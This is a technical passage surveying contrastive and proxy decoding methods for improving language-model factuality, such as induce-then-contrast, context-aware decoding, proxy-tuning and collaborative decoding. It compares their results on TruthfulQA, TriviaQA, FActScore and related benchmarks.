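A small model's or early layer's mistakes come from its limited size or depth, and they may differ from the expert's. The alternative is to build an amateur with the required faults. DExperts, an early example in Wang and colleagues' survey of decoding methods, makes text less toxic by contrasting an expert with an "anti-expert". *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to false statements. Its method, induce-then-contrast decoding, trains a copy of the model to be wrong and subtracts the copy's scores from the original's.

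### Training a copy to be wrong

The method has a preparation stage, which happens once, and a subtraction at every token:

1. Collect fluent but false text. A true sentence such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" might become "Marie Curie was born in Kraków in 1871".
2. Fine-tune a copy of the expert on this text, so that the copy assigns the false versions a higher probability.
3. During generation, run the original and the copy on the same text so far.
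4. Subtract the copy's log-probabilities from the original's, as with two models of different sizes, and pick a token from the adjusted scores.

For question answering, Zhang and colleagues took the false text from HaluEval, a data set in which ChatGPT wrote plausible wrong answers. For biographies, they trained a separate amateur model on falsified biographies of people with Wikipedia articles.

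Fine-tuning minimises the usual loss,

$$-\sum_j \log p_a(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}),$$

where $y$ is the false text. In the Curie example, only the town and the year differ from the true sentence. The copy already predicts the other words well, so training should mainly change its predictions for towns and years. Elsewhere the two models nearly agree, their ratio is close to one, and the subtraction has little effect.

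A copy of the expert trained on falsehoods comes closer to what the method needs than a small model does. In the earlier example where subtracting a small amateur weakened the right answer, the expert gave that answer 0.60 and a wrong one 0.10. If an amateur trained on falsehoods gives them 0.20 and 0.50, the ratios of expert to amateur probability are 3 and 0.2, and a contrast strength of 0.5 raises the right answer's share of the two from 86% to 96%. The trained copy also has the same vocabulary and original training text as the expert, and most of the same tendencies. Unlike a small model, it has already learned whatever superstitions the expert learned.

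However, this training can also make subtraction favour a false answer. For most questions that the original model can answer, it gives false answers a low probability. The copy can therefore reduce its loss by learning to avoid the original's top answer, whether or not that answer is true. Suppose the original gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.50 as the capital of Washington State and "Olympia", the correct answer, 0.35. If the copy has learned to avoid the top answer and gives them 0.20 and 0.55, subtraction at the same strength increases Seattle's share of the two from 59% to 74%. To correct a misconception, the copy must give it a higher probability relative to the true answer than the original does, so the kind of falsehood in the training data matters.

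Using a model fine-tuned to give false answers takes more work and computation than using DoLa or a small amateur. Someone has to produce the false text and fine-tune a copy of each model on it. Every token then needs a second pass through a network as large as the expert, which doubles the computation. By comparison, a 125-million-parameter amateur adds about 1% to the computation of a 13-billion-parameter expert.

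### TruthfulQA and biographies

*Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for the chat versions of Llama 2. The last column shows the percentage of FActScore prompts that the model answered with biographical information.

| Model | Decoding | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FActScore | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Plain | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 | 63.8 | 37.5 |
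| 7B | DoLa | 32.9 | 60.8 | 29.5 | 61.3 | 40.7 |
| 7B | Induce-then-contrast | 46.3 | 69.1 | 41.2 | 66.3 | 36.1 |
| 13B | Plain | 37.7 | 55.6 | 28.2 | 52.5 | 77.0 |
| 13B | Two-model (7B amateur) | 28.2 | 54.9 | 29.8 | 53.5 | 74.2 |
| 13B | DoLa | 37.3 | 61.8 | 32.7 | 59.8 | 55.8 |
| 13B | Induce-then-contrast | 45.6 | 67.5 | 42.3 | 59.5 | 46.9 |

On TruthfulQA, induce-then-contrast decoding clearly beat the other contrastive methods. It raised MC1 by about eight points in both models, while DoLa lowered MC1. A wider spread of scores cannot explain this gain.

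Style might explain some of the gain. A copy trained on false answers learns their style as well as their claims, and the success of TurnTrout's decision tree suggests that TruthfulQA's answers contain stylistic cues. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers and people wrote TruthfulQA's, which limits the overlap in style but doesn't rule it out. A useful control would be an amateur trained on true answers in the same wording and tone. If subtracting that model also raised the scores, the falsehood of the training answers would not explain the gain.

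The biography scores depend heavily on how often the model replies. Plain Llama 2 13B scored 11 points below the 7B model and replied about twice as often. If the smaller model declines mainly when the person is obscure, it is graded on people who are easier to write about. At 13B, induce-then-contrast decoding raised the score by seven points but cut the reply rate from 77% to 47%.

Multiplying the reply rate, the average number of claims per reply and the score gives a rough count of true and false claims for each name in the test:

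| Model | Decoding | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Plain | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| 7B | Induce-then-contrast | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| 13B | Plain | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| 13B | DoLa | 15.6 | 10.5 |
| 13B | Induce-then-contrast | 12.1 | 8.2 |

At 13B, the method removed more than five false claims per name but also three true ones. DoLa removed fewer false claims and kept the true ones. At 7B, the method slightly improved the counts of both false and true claims, but this result is based on fewer than 200 biographies.

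These figures probably come from a single set of runs. *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2024) takes its FActScore baselines from Zhang and colleagues, and Bi and colleagues report 7B figures that are identical to the decimal. The two later papers therefore don't independently confirm the figures.

### Questions unlike the training data

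Jin and colleagues did run their own tests on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They used the amateur trained on HaluEval and tuned nothing on the two test sets. The models wrote full answers, which counted as correct if they contained an accepted answer anywhere. In each cell, the TriviaQA score comes first and the Natural Questions score second:

| Decoding | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | Mistral 7B |
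|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69.7 / 36.3 | 75.9 / 40.7 | 77.4 / 43.1 |
| DoLa | 70.1 / 37.3 | 77.3 / 41.1 | 77.9 / 41.1 |
| Induce-then-contrast | 69.1 / 37.4 | 77.0 / 42.7 | 77.4 / 45.5 |
| Collaborative | 72.4 / 36.5 | 79.9 / 44.0 | 80.1 / 47.3 |

Induce-then-contrast decoding's large advantage over DoLa on TruthfulQA did not carry over to TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, it scored slightly below DoLa in all three models and within about a point of greedy decoding. On Natural Questions, it beat greedy decoding every time, by 1.1 to 2.4 points. Jin and colleagues ran each test once and estimate a standard deviation of about 0.4 points for TriviaQA and 0.6 for Natural Questions, so the Natural Questions gain is probably real but small. Longer answers could account for part of it, because they have more chances to contain the accepted string.

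At least in the Llama models, chat training had lowered factual accuracy, so there was some to recover. Before that training, Llama 2 7B answered 76.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly when Jin and colleagues gave it five worked examples. The chat version answered 69.7% correctly, and subtracting an untruthful copy's predictions recovered none of the difference. Collaborative decoding, which lets the untuned model write the words that a classifier marks as factual, did better on five of the six tests in the table.

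A method fitted to one benchmark can transfer badly to others. Inference-time intervention learns its corrections from TruthfulQA answers, and the version that Jin and colleagues tested reduced Llama 2 7B's score from 69.7% to 48.8% on TriviaQA and from 36.3% to 22.7% on Natural Questions. Induce-then-contrast decoding caused no comparable drop. Jin and colleagues attribute its good FActScore result to training on the same kind of text as the test, and the switch from a question-answering amateur to a biography amateur supports this explanation. Someone who wants more accurate medical answers, for example, may first have to make a set of false medical answers.

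### Prompts and other ways to induce errors

An amateur can also be the same model with a different instruction, such as to make up its answers. This requires no false text or training, but each token still takes two passes. For example, after "The capital of Washington State is", the expert predicts the next word under a normal prompt, and the amateur predicts it under the instruction to make up answers. Ideally, the two predictions differ only in how likely they make true and false cities.

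A negative prompt may make a chat model likely to refuse, in which case the subtraction penalises words of refusal and barely affects the choice between cities. The prompt can also change the answer's tone and length, and the subtraction will act on those changes too. ROSE, another method in Wang and colleagues' survey, also contrasts pairs of opposed prompts, but to make answers safer rather than more factual.

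Two later methods do not require collecting false statements. *DHI* (2026) still trains the weak model, but on true text with a modified loss. *HICD* (2025) does no training and instead disperses the model's attention, so the words the model should rely on contribute less. It then applies the same weighted subtraction that O'Brien and Lewis used for two models.

It is hard to make a model less factual without damaging its other abilities. Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that the weakened model may lose ordinary command of language along with the unwanted bias. The contrast then rewards fluent wording as well as true content, and we can't tell from a better score which of the two produced it.

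### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

Subtracting an untruthful model can cause problems when the user supplies information that the model would otherwise treat as false. Bi and colleagues tested this with MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions with altered facts. One prompt states that Stan Lee created the TV programme WWE Velocity and that the official language of the United States is German. It then asks for the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen, and the expected answer is "German".

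With three worked examples in the prompt, plain Llama 2 7B Chat gave the expected answer to 68.5% of the questions, compared with 52.3% with DoLa and 50.1% with induce-then-contrast decoding. The 13B model's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 58.3% with DoLa and to 59.5% with induce-then-contrast decoding. Under a procedure that splits each question into single steps, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 39.4% with DoLa and to 29.8% with induce-then-contrast decoding.

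An amateur that favours falsehoods will give "German" a high score, so subtracting its scores lowers the score of the answer that the prompt requires. DoLa has no such amateur, yet its performance also fell sharply, so this cannot be the only cause. Bi and colleagues found that the methods raised the logits of answers from the model's memory and lowered the logits of newly supplied answers, which is some evidence that they strengthen the model's stored knowledge. That effect is a drawback in any system that gives the model current documents to correct outdated knowledge.

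### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding does the reverse and subtracts the model's memory. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the same model twice, once with a document $c$ and the question $x$, and once with the question alone. With $\beta$ as the contrast strength, the score of token $i$ is

$$s_i = (1+\beta)\, z_i(c, x) - \beta\, z_i(x).$$

In the paper's example, the document lists Argentina's football World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers that the country has won two. Suppose the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.50 and "Three" 0.40 with the document, and 0.80 and 0.05 without it. At $\beta = 1$, the weights are $0.50^2/0.80 = 0.31$ and $0.40^2/0.05 = 3.2$, so the answer changes to "Three".

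Shi and colleagues tested this on two kinds of conflict between prompt and memory. MemoTrap asks for a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar ending, such as "Better late than" followed by "early". NQ-Swap takes Natural Questions items with a supporting document and replaces the answer in the document with a random name, which the model is supposed to repeat. The table gives the score for greedy decoding first and for context-aware decoding second:

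| Model | MemoTrap | NQ-Swap | Natural Questions, true document |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 28.4 / 41.0 | 14.7 / 29.0 | 29.4 / 35.5 |
| LLaMA-30B | 25.8 / 50.6 | 9.6 / 37.7 | 23.8 / 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0 / 88.7 | 73.0 / 77.1 | 85.5 / 82.5 |

These effects are much larger than any contrastive method has had on recall. In the OPT family, the gains on the two conflict tests grew with model size, which Shi and colleagues attribute to larger models relying more on memory. FLAN-T5, which had seen Natural Questions in training and already used the document well, lost three points when the document was true.

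News summaries also became more consistent with their articles in all eight models tested. For LLaMA-30B on one set of articles, an automatic consistency score rose from 76.8 to 87.8. The baseline used top-p sampling, however, and context-aware decoding multiplies the main logits by 1.5 at the strength used here. That makes sampling less random, much like a lower temperature, so part of the improvement may not depend on the subtraction. The question-answering tests used greedy decoding, so they don't have this problem.

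None of this improves recall. If there is no document, the two passes are identical and the score reduces to

$$(1+\beta)z_i - \beta z_i = z_i,$$

which is ordinary decoding. The same happens, as Shi and colleagues note, when a document has no effect on the prediction. A correct answer on NQ-Swap is in fact a false statement about the world, copied faithfully from the page. Huang makes the same point about a passage with a wrong date: the date may be the token that depends most on the passage, so the contrast can make the answer more faithful and less true at once.

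Later variants try to adjust for poor documents. Wang and colleagues mention adaptive contrastive decoding, meant for noisy contexts, and a method that uses irrelevant passages as negative samples. Huang describes contrastive decoding with abstention, which combines the logits from three prompts: one without the document, one with it, and one that tells the model to decline. The weights depend on how confident the model is under each of the first two prompts compared with a prompt that has no content. This weighting offers no protection when the model is confident about a false passage.

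## Adding the difference between a tuned and an untuned model

The contrasts described so far subtract one set of scores from another, so any difference between the two, including in style, affects the result. Proxy-tuning narrows the contrast by using a third model. It takes the difference between a small model's scores with and without tuning, and adds it to the scores of a large untuned model. Since the small models generally know fewer facts than the large one, the method also helps show how much of a gain in truthfulness depends on knowledge.

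### From DExperts to proxy-tuning

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, introduced the formula to make generated text less toxic. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones, then adjusted the scores of the original model:

$$s_i = z_i + \beta\,(z_i^{+} - z_i^{-}),$$

where $z_i$ is the original model's logit for token $i$, $z_i^{+}$ the harmless copy's and $z_i^{-}$ the toxic copy's. In probabilities, this multiplies the original $p(i)$ by $(p^{+}(i)/p^{-}(i))^{\beta}$. If the original model also takes the place of the harmless copy, the formula becomes $(1+\beta)z_i - \beta z_i^{-}$, which is the weighted contrastive score.

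In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52% of harmless prompts. Subtracting the toxic copy alone reduced this to 19%, and using both copies reduced it to 13%. The text was also more fluent with both copies than with the toxic copy alone. The toxic copy had learned the style of online comments as well as their toxicity, so subtracting it alone penalises that style too. The harmless copy had learned a similar style, so much of the style cancels out when both are used. Induce-then-contrast decoding has no second copy to cancel the style of its false answers.

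Proxy-tuning applies the formula to models of different sizes. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, a later paper with the same first author, compute

$$s_i = z_i^{\text{large}} + z_i^{\text{tuned}} - z_i^{\text{small}},$$

where "large" is a large base model (one without chat training), "small" is a small base model and "tuned" is the same small model after training. Grouping the terms differently gives

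$$s_i = z_i^{\text{tuned}} + (z_i^{\text{large}} - z_i^{\text{small}}).$$

The part in brackets is the original contrastive score, with the small base model as the amateur. We can therefore see proxy-tuning as adding the small model's training to a large model, or as adding the large model's knowledge to a small chat model.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, derive the same formula from reinforcement learning. They treat tuning as a search for the model that earns the highest reward $r$, minus a penalty of weight $\kappa$ for moving away from the base model. The best solution for a prompt $x$ and answer $y$ is

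$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\kappa}.$$

Taking logarithms shows that $\log p_{\text{tuned}} - \log p_{\text{base}}$ equals $r/\kappa$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. For any tuned model and its base, this difference in log-probability therefore acts as a reward, which proxy-tuning transfers to a larger base model. Proxy-tuning cannot normalise over every possible answer, so it normalises one token at a time, which is an approximation.

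The formula has no plausibility mask. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the small model on GSM8K solutions, which put four hash signs before the final number. More than 99.7% of the proxy-tuned models' solutions followed this format, although the large base model had never been trained on it. A mask based on the large model's probabilities could have blocked those signs. Mitchell and colleagues switched off the large model's correction for tokens to which the small tuned model gave a low probability. The mildest setting reduced factual errors from 0.30 to 0.29 per answer, but the two stricter ones increased them to 0.35.

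### The capital and the mirror

The Washington example shows how this method differs from subtracting an amateur. The large and small base models have the same invented probabilities as the earlier expert and amateur, and chat training has added nothing to the small model's knowledge of capitals. The second question is what happens if you smash a mirror. "Seven" starts an answer about seven years of bad luck, "There" starts "There is no scientific evidence", and "Glass" starts a remark about broken glass. The last two columns are normalised over the three tokens listed.

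| Token | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Subtracting small base (β = 0.5) | Proxy-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Olympia | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Spokane | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Seven | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| There | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Glass | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

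On the capital question, subtracting the small base model gives "Olympia", as before, but proxy-tuning leaves "Seattle" as the most likely answer because the two small models agree and their difference is zero. On the mirror question, subtraction strengthens the superstition, because the large model has learned that better than the small one too. Proxy-tuning multiplies the probability of "There" by 0.70/0.10, or 7, and that of "Seven" by 0.05/0.40, or an eighth, so the answer starts with a denial even though the method adds no knowledge about mirrors.

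### How much of the gap it closes

Liu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and its chat version as the small pair, and the 13B and 70B base models as the large ones. AlpacaFarm measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answer over an older OpenAI model's answer, and ToxiGen measures how often a model continues a list of hateful statements with another toxic one. All figures are percentages, and lower is better for ToxiGen.

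| Model | AlpacaFarm | GSM8K | ToxiGen | TruthfulQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 |
| 13B base | 2.1 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 38.6 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 83.4 | 26.4 | 0.1 | 57.4 |
| 13B chat | 87.3 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B base | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 42.3 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| 70B chat | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 |

Including the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, they report that proxy-tuning closes on average 91.1% of the gap between base and chat model at 13B and 88.1% at 70B. (The rounded scores give 91.8% and 87.3%.) However, the 7B chat model on its own would close about 87% of the gap at 13B and 76% at 70B by the same measure. The large base therefore adds only about 5 and 11 points to what the small chat model already achieves. The average also hides large differences between the tests. At 70B, proxy-tuning closes about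 half the gap on GSM8K and two thirds on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, but more than the whole gap on open-ended TruthfulQA:

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B base | 56.9 | 90.7 | 49.1 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 90.5 | 91.4 | 82.0 |
| 13B chat | 87.3 | 93.0 | 80.4 |
| 70B base | 60.0 | 93.6 | 53.9 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 92.3 | 92.8 | 85.1 |
| 70B chat | 85.8 | 93.8 | 79.6 |

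In the last column, the proxy-tuned model's lead of 1.6 points over the chat model at 13B could be chance. At 70B, the lead is 5.5 points, mainly because the proxy-tuned model's answers are more often truthful. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning may damage stored knowledge that proxy-tuning preserves. This is probably not the main explanation, because the 70B chat model beats the proxy-tuned one by nine points on the multiple-choice test. A simpler explanation is that proxy-tuning copied the 7B chat model's way of answering, which had already earned a higher score on the open-ended test (81.3%) than either of the larger chat models achieved.

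The comparison with the base models on TruthfulQA is flawed because every chat model received a system prompt telling it to explain when a question makes no sense and not to share false information, while the base models received only the question. In the proxy-tuned combination, the small chat model had this prompt and the small base model did not, so the difference between them includes the effects of both the instruction and the training. Giving the base models the same instruction would show how much of the gain comes from the instruction.

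An independent test in *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) was less favourable to proxy-tuning. It compared the method with averaging the predictions of the large base model and the small chat model, on 200 questions from each of 11 benchmarks, most of them for reasoning. Proxy-tuning did better with Llama 2 (53.2% against 48.0%), but averaging did better with Google's Gemma 2 (65.9% against 61.2%). The two were about equal with OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

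### Models with different vocabularies

Proxy-tuning normally requires all three models to split text into the same tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed this restriction by converting each model's token predictions into predictions of the next byte. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and it has 256 possible values whatever the model's vocabulary.

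Suppose the text so far ends in "hypot". The method lists the valid token sequences that cover these letters, including those whose last token extends beyond them. It then groups the sequences by the letter that comes next, so that "hypothesis" counts towards "h" and "hypotenuse" towards "e". Adding up the probabilities in each group gives the next-byte distribution. All three models then predict bytes, so the usual sum works again.

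Hayase and colleagues used this method to steer Llama 3.1 8B with OLMo 2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. On MMLU, a test of multiple-choice exam questions, the Llama base model scored 27.8%, the small tuned model 35.2% and the combination 59.5%. The small model cannot have supplied all the missing knowledge, since it did much worse alone. The Llama base model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because it had trouble following the instructions, and the small pair helped it use what it knew. The same method also transferred step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K.

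### What the small pair changes

Liu and colleagues compared the 13B base model with its proxy-tuned version at every token to see which words proxy-tuning affects. On open-ended TruthfulQA, proxy-tuning changed the most likely token at 18% of positions, most often near the start of an answer. The ten words whose probability rose most included "There", "While", "common" and "provide", typically in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "While some people may", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". These phrases are ways to question the premise, qualify the answer or decline to give one.

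On GSM8K, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 on the left-hand side of equations, which sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right-hand side, which gives the result. "Tuning Language Models by Proxy" concludes that instruction tuning mainly influences reasoning and style rather than adding knowledge.

Neither measurement could have detected much factual recall. The TruthfulQA list includes only words that occurred at least 100 times in the answers, which excludes nearly all names and dates. The right-hand side of an equation is the result of a calculation, so it doesn't test whether the model remembers a fact.

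Mitchell and colleagues instead compared the combination with the small chat model, which shows what the large base contributes. Most tokens barely changed. In their example, an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of the largest shifts was in the calorie count. This single example is consistent with the small pair supplying the form of the answer and the large base supplying the details.

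Fei and colleagues provide broader evidence that tuning has similar effects in models of different sizes. On open-ended instructions, the first choice of Llama 2 70B Chat was among the 7B chat model's top three at about 70% of the positions where chat training had substantially changed the prediction. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) proposes another way to isolate such changes, by training only an addition to the base model's output head until the predictions resemble those of the tuned model. The layers below stay unchanged, so the addition can change the wording but not how the model processes the question.

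### Where the truthfulness comes from

Proxy-tuning raised the truthful rate of both base models by more than 30 points, using a small tuned model and its untuned version, which generally contain less factual knowledge than the base models. The gain could come from how the answers are framed, from refusals, or from knowledge that was already in the large base model but missing from its answers.

Bare refusals explain little of the gain in truthfulness at normal strength, because they would have lowered the informative rate, which hardly changed (90.7% to 91.4% at 13B and 93.6% to 92.8% at 70B). Stronger weights on the small pair's difference did eventually make answers less informative. Unlike a bare refusal, an answer that rejects a false premise, such as "There is no evidence that breaking a mirror brings bad luck", counts as both truthful and informative.

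The combined score was 81.3% for the 7B chat model alone, 82.0% with the 13B base and 85.1% with the 70B base. A larger base should have made a bigger difference if the gain came from better use of stored knowledge. The large model's knowledge may explain the last few points, but the small chat model reached most of the score without it. This suggests that the gain came mainly from framing, including the rejection of false premises.

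Framing should help less with plain factual questions, which don't invite the model to repeat a myth. Tests of Llama 2 by Jin and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues show the two kinds of question moving in opposite directions after the same chat training:

| Model | TriviaQA: base | TriviaQA: chat | Open-ended TruthfulQA: base | Open-ended TruthfulQA: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 83.4 | 75.9 | 49.1 | 80.4 |
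| Llama 2 70B | 91.4 | 83.3 | 53.9 | 79.6 |

The prompts favoured the base models on TriviaQA, by giving them five worked examples, and the chat models on TruthfulQA, by giving them the system prompt. The size of each change is therefore uncertain, but better factual recall from chat training would not easily explain the pattern alone.

Jin and colleagues also exaggerated the effect of chat training by using a chat model as the expert and its own base model as the amateur. Compared with greedy decoding, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 1.5 points for Llama 2 7B and 1.3 for Mistral 7B, and rose by 1.0 for Llama 2 13B. Natural Questions scores rose by about one point or less for all three models. Exaggerating the difference thus had little effect on factual recall, although Liu and colleagues found that it steadily increased the truthful rate on TruthfulQA.

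The large base model's knowledge does matter when a test measures it more directly. Mitchell and colleagues used GPT-4 to count factual errors in answers to everyday requests and to questions from a forum for simple explanations. Adding the small pair's difference to a large base produced nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that came from replacing the small chat model with the large one. Adding a large pair's difference to a small base mostly made answers more helpful instead. They illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model favors places as answers but cannot identify the right one, while the large base favors the right city but also tends to give a year.

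The judging in that study was rough, with crowd workers and GPT-4 agreeing on whether an answer contained any error in only 61 of 100 cases, when about half the answers had one. The researchers carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and found GPT-4 right in 77% of them, which suggests the crowd workers were the less reliable judges.

TriviaQA results from Liu and colleagues support the same division, but also show how easily a gain from learning the answer format can be mistaken for a gain in knowledge. They trained the 7B model on TriviaQA questions and counted only exact matches with an accepted answer. The 70B base scored 45.2% alone and 62.7% with the difference between the tuned and untuned 7B models added, close to the 63.1% of a 70B model trained directly. Much of that rise probably came from learning to give a short answer in the expected form. The tuned 7B model scored 55.8% alone,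 so the 70B base's additional knowledge added about seven points. Using the 13B base instead gave 55.9%, essentially no improvement over the tuned 7B model.

The small pair can also transfer facts if the tuned model was trained on them. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on news articles retrieved for the questions in a current-affairs test, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Applying the difference to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. The method transfers whatever training changed, and chat training changes how a model answers much more than the facts it has learned.

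### Switching models at critical tokens

If the base remembers facts better and the chat model answers questions better, a program could let each write the words it is good at. Collaborative decoding, the method of Jin and colleagues, does this by switching between models instead of adding their scores. A classifier looks for critical tokens, which are parts of names, numbers, dates and similar details that leave little room for variation. For each token, the method works as follows:

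1. The chat model proposes a token.
2. The classifier reads the question, the answer so far and the proposed token, and decides whether the token is critical.
3. If it is, the base model replaces it with its own most likely token. If not, the proposed token stays.
4. All three models continue from the extended text.

To train the classifier, Jin and colleagues had Llama 2 70B Chat write questions about Wikipedia articles, answer them and mark the critical words. The answers did not need to be correct, because the classifier learns only where facts occur. About 11% of tokens were critical. The classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, labelled 83% of all tokens correctly.

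With Llama 2 70B, collaborative decoding scored 88.0% on TriviaQA and 51.9% on Natural Questions, compared with 83.3% and 46.7% for the chat model with greedy decoding. This closes more than half of the gap between the chat model and the base model on TriviaQA, and most of it on Natural Questions. When the chat model chose greedily at the selected tokens without the base model's help, it scored 84.0% and 46.3%, so most of the improvement comes from the base model's knowledge.

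Collaborative decoding corrected one answer in which a familiar name had displaced the right one. When asked which artist married Jane Asher in 1981, Llama 2 70B Chat named Paul McCartney, to whom she had once been engaged. With collaborative decoding, the base model supplied the correct name, Gerald Scarfe, and the chat model supplied the rest of the sentence.

Jin and colleagues also combined models of different sizes. A 13B chat model with a 70B base scored 84.9% on TriviaQA and 47.8% on Natural Questions, slightly more than the 70B chat model on both. A 7B chat model scored 80.4% and 43.8% with the 70B base, and 72.4% and 36.5% with the 7B base. These results fit the view that recall depends mainly on the base, since only the base changed between the two combinations that used the 7B chat model.

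In Nudging, a method by Fei and colleagues, the large base model writes most of the answer, and a small chat model supplies a word whenever the base model's top token has a probability below a threshold, such as 0.4 for Llama 2. This affects only about 10% of tokens. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B scored 26.6% alone and 57.4% with the 7B chat model, equal to the 70B chat model and well above the 7B chat model's 40.9%. Evidently, a few well-placed words can be enough to make the base model use the knowledge it contains. But the top token's probability may be low either because the sentence can be phrased in many ways or because the base model lacks a fact. In the second case, the word comes from the small model, which probably contains less knowledge.

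On Natural Questions, collaborative decoding with the 7B Llama pair scored barely higher than the chat model's greedy decoding, and on biographies its FActScore was about the same. The method depends on chat training having damaged recall. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that newer training methods may avoid this damage, in which case switching to the base model would no longer help without a redesign.

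## Reasoning benchmarks against factual recall

Subtracting a small amateur model's predictions from a large expert model's tends to help with problems solved in several written steps, but it slightly lowers scores on questions that ask for one fact. The clearest evidence comes from O'Brien and Lewis, who tested both kinds of task with the same models and settings. Chat training had a somewhat similar effect on the Llama 2 models, making them better at framing answers and worse at TriviaQA.

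Their experts were the original LLaMA models, without chat training. The amateur had 1.5 billion parameters and the same design and training text. For the reasoning problems, each prompt contained eight worked examples with the steps written out. These are the scores for LLaMA-65B, with a contrast strength of 0 (plain) and 0.5:

| Test | What the model does | Plain | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
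| GSM8K | Solves school mathematics problems in steps | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| ASDiv | The same, with simpler problems | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| SVAMP | The same, with reworded simple problems | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| MATH | Solves competition problems in steps | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| StrategyQA | Reasons in steps to a yes or no | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | Reasons in steps about everyday knowledge | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| HellaSwag | Ranks four endings to a short description | 84.2 | 87.4 |
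| OpenBookQA | Ranks answers to elementary science questions | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| TriviaQA | Writes a short factual answer | 72.2 | 69.9 |

At other strengths, GSM8K reached 57.7% ($\beta = 0.25$) and HellaSwag 88.0% ($\beta = 1$).

GSM8K accuracy improved at every size. At $\beta = 0.5$, it rose from 10.7% to 13.6% for the 7B expert, from 17.0% to 22.9% at 13B and from 35.2% to 43.4% at 30B. Contrast also improved a stronger baseline, in which the 65B model sampled 20 solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer. Accuracy was 68.0% without contrast and 74.0% with it.

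On MATH, three of the four experts lost a fraction of a point and one gained 1.2. O'Brien and Lewis conjecture that subtraction amplifies skills the expert has learned better than the amateur, so it cannot help with problems far beyond the expert's ability. On the commonsense benchmarks, CommonsenseQA scores fell at all four sizes, by up to 3.6 points, while StrategyQA scores rose at two sizes and fell at the other two.

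HellaSwag is one of the paper's eight multiple-choice tests in which the model only ranks the answers. The paper gives their average as 72.4% without contrast and 74.9% at $\beta = 0.5$, but the eight contrastive scores average 73.5%. Most of that gain comes from HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, while the other six scores move by a point or less. HellaSwag's gain may also come partly from the contrast favoring the ending a person wrote, rather than from better reasoning. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and in Li and colleagues' measurements, subtracting an amateur moved human text ahead of repetitive machine text.

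### Losses on single facts

The OpenBookQA loss amounts to about 11 of the test's 500 questions, which could be chance. TriviaQA has thousands of questions, so its loss of 2.3 points is harder to dismiss. (The paper prints the two differences as 2.4 and 2.1, which do not match its own scores.)

O'Brien and Lewis add a caution about TriviaQA's lists of accepted answers. They checked 100 answers marked wrong from each method by hand, and found that 49 of the plain model's and 46 of the contrastive ones were in fact correct. Extending those rates to all the answers marked wrong gives

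$$72.2 + 0.49 \times 27.8 = 85.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 69.9 + 0.46 \times 30.1 = 83.7.$$

The loss is still about two points, but with only 100 answers checked per method, the standard error of the corrected difference is also about two points. The check shows that TriviaQA understates the accuracy of both methods, but not whether the contrast lost facts or only produced more phrasings that the lists omit.

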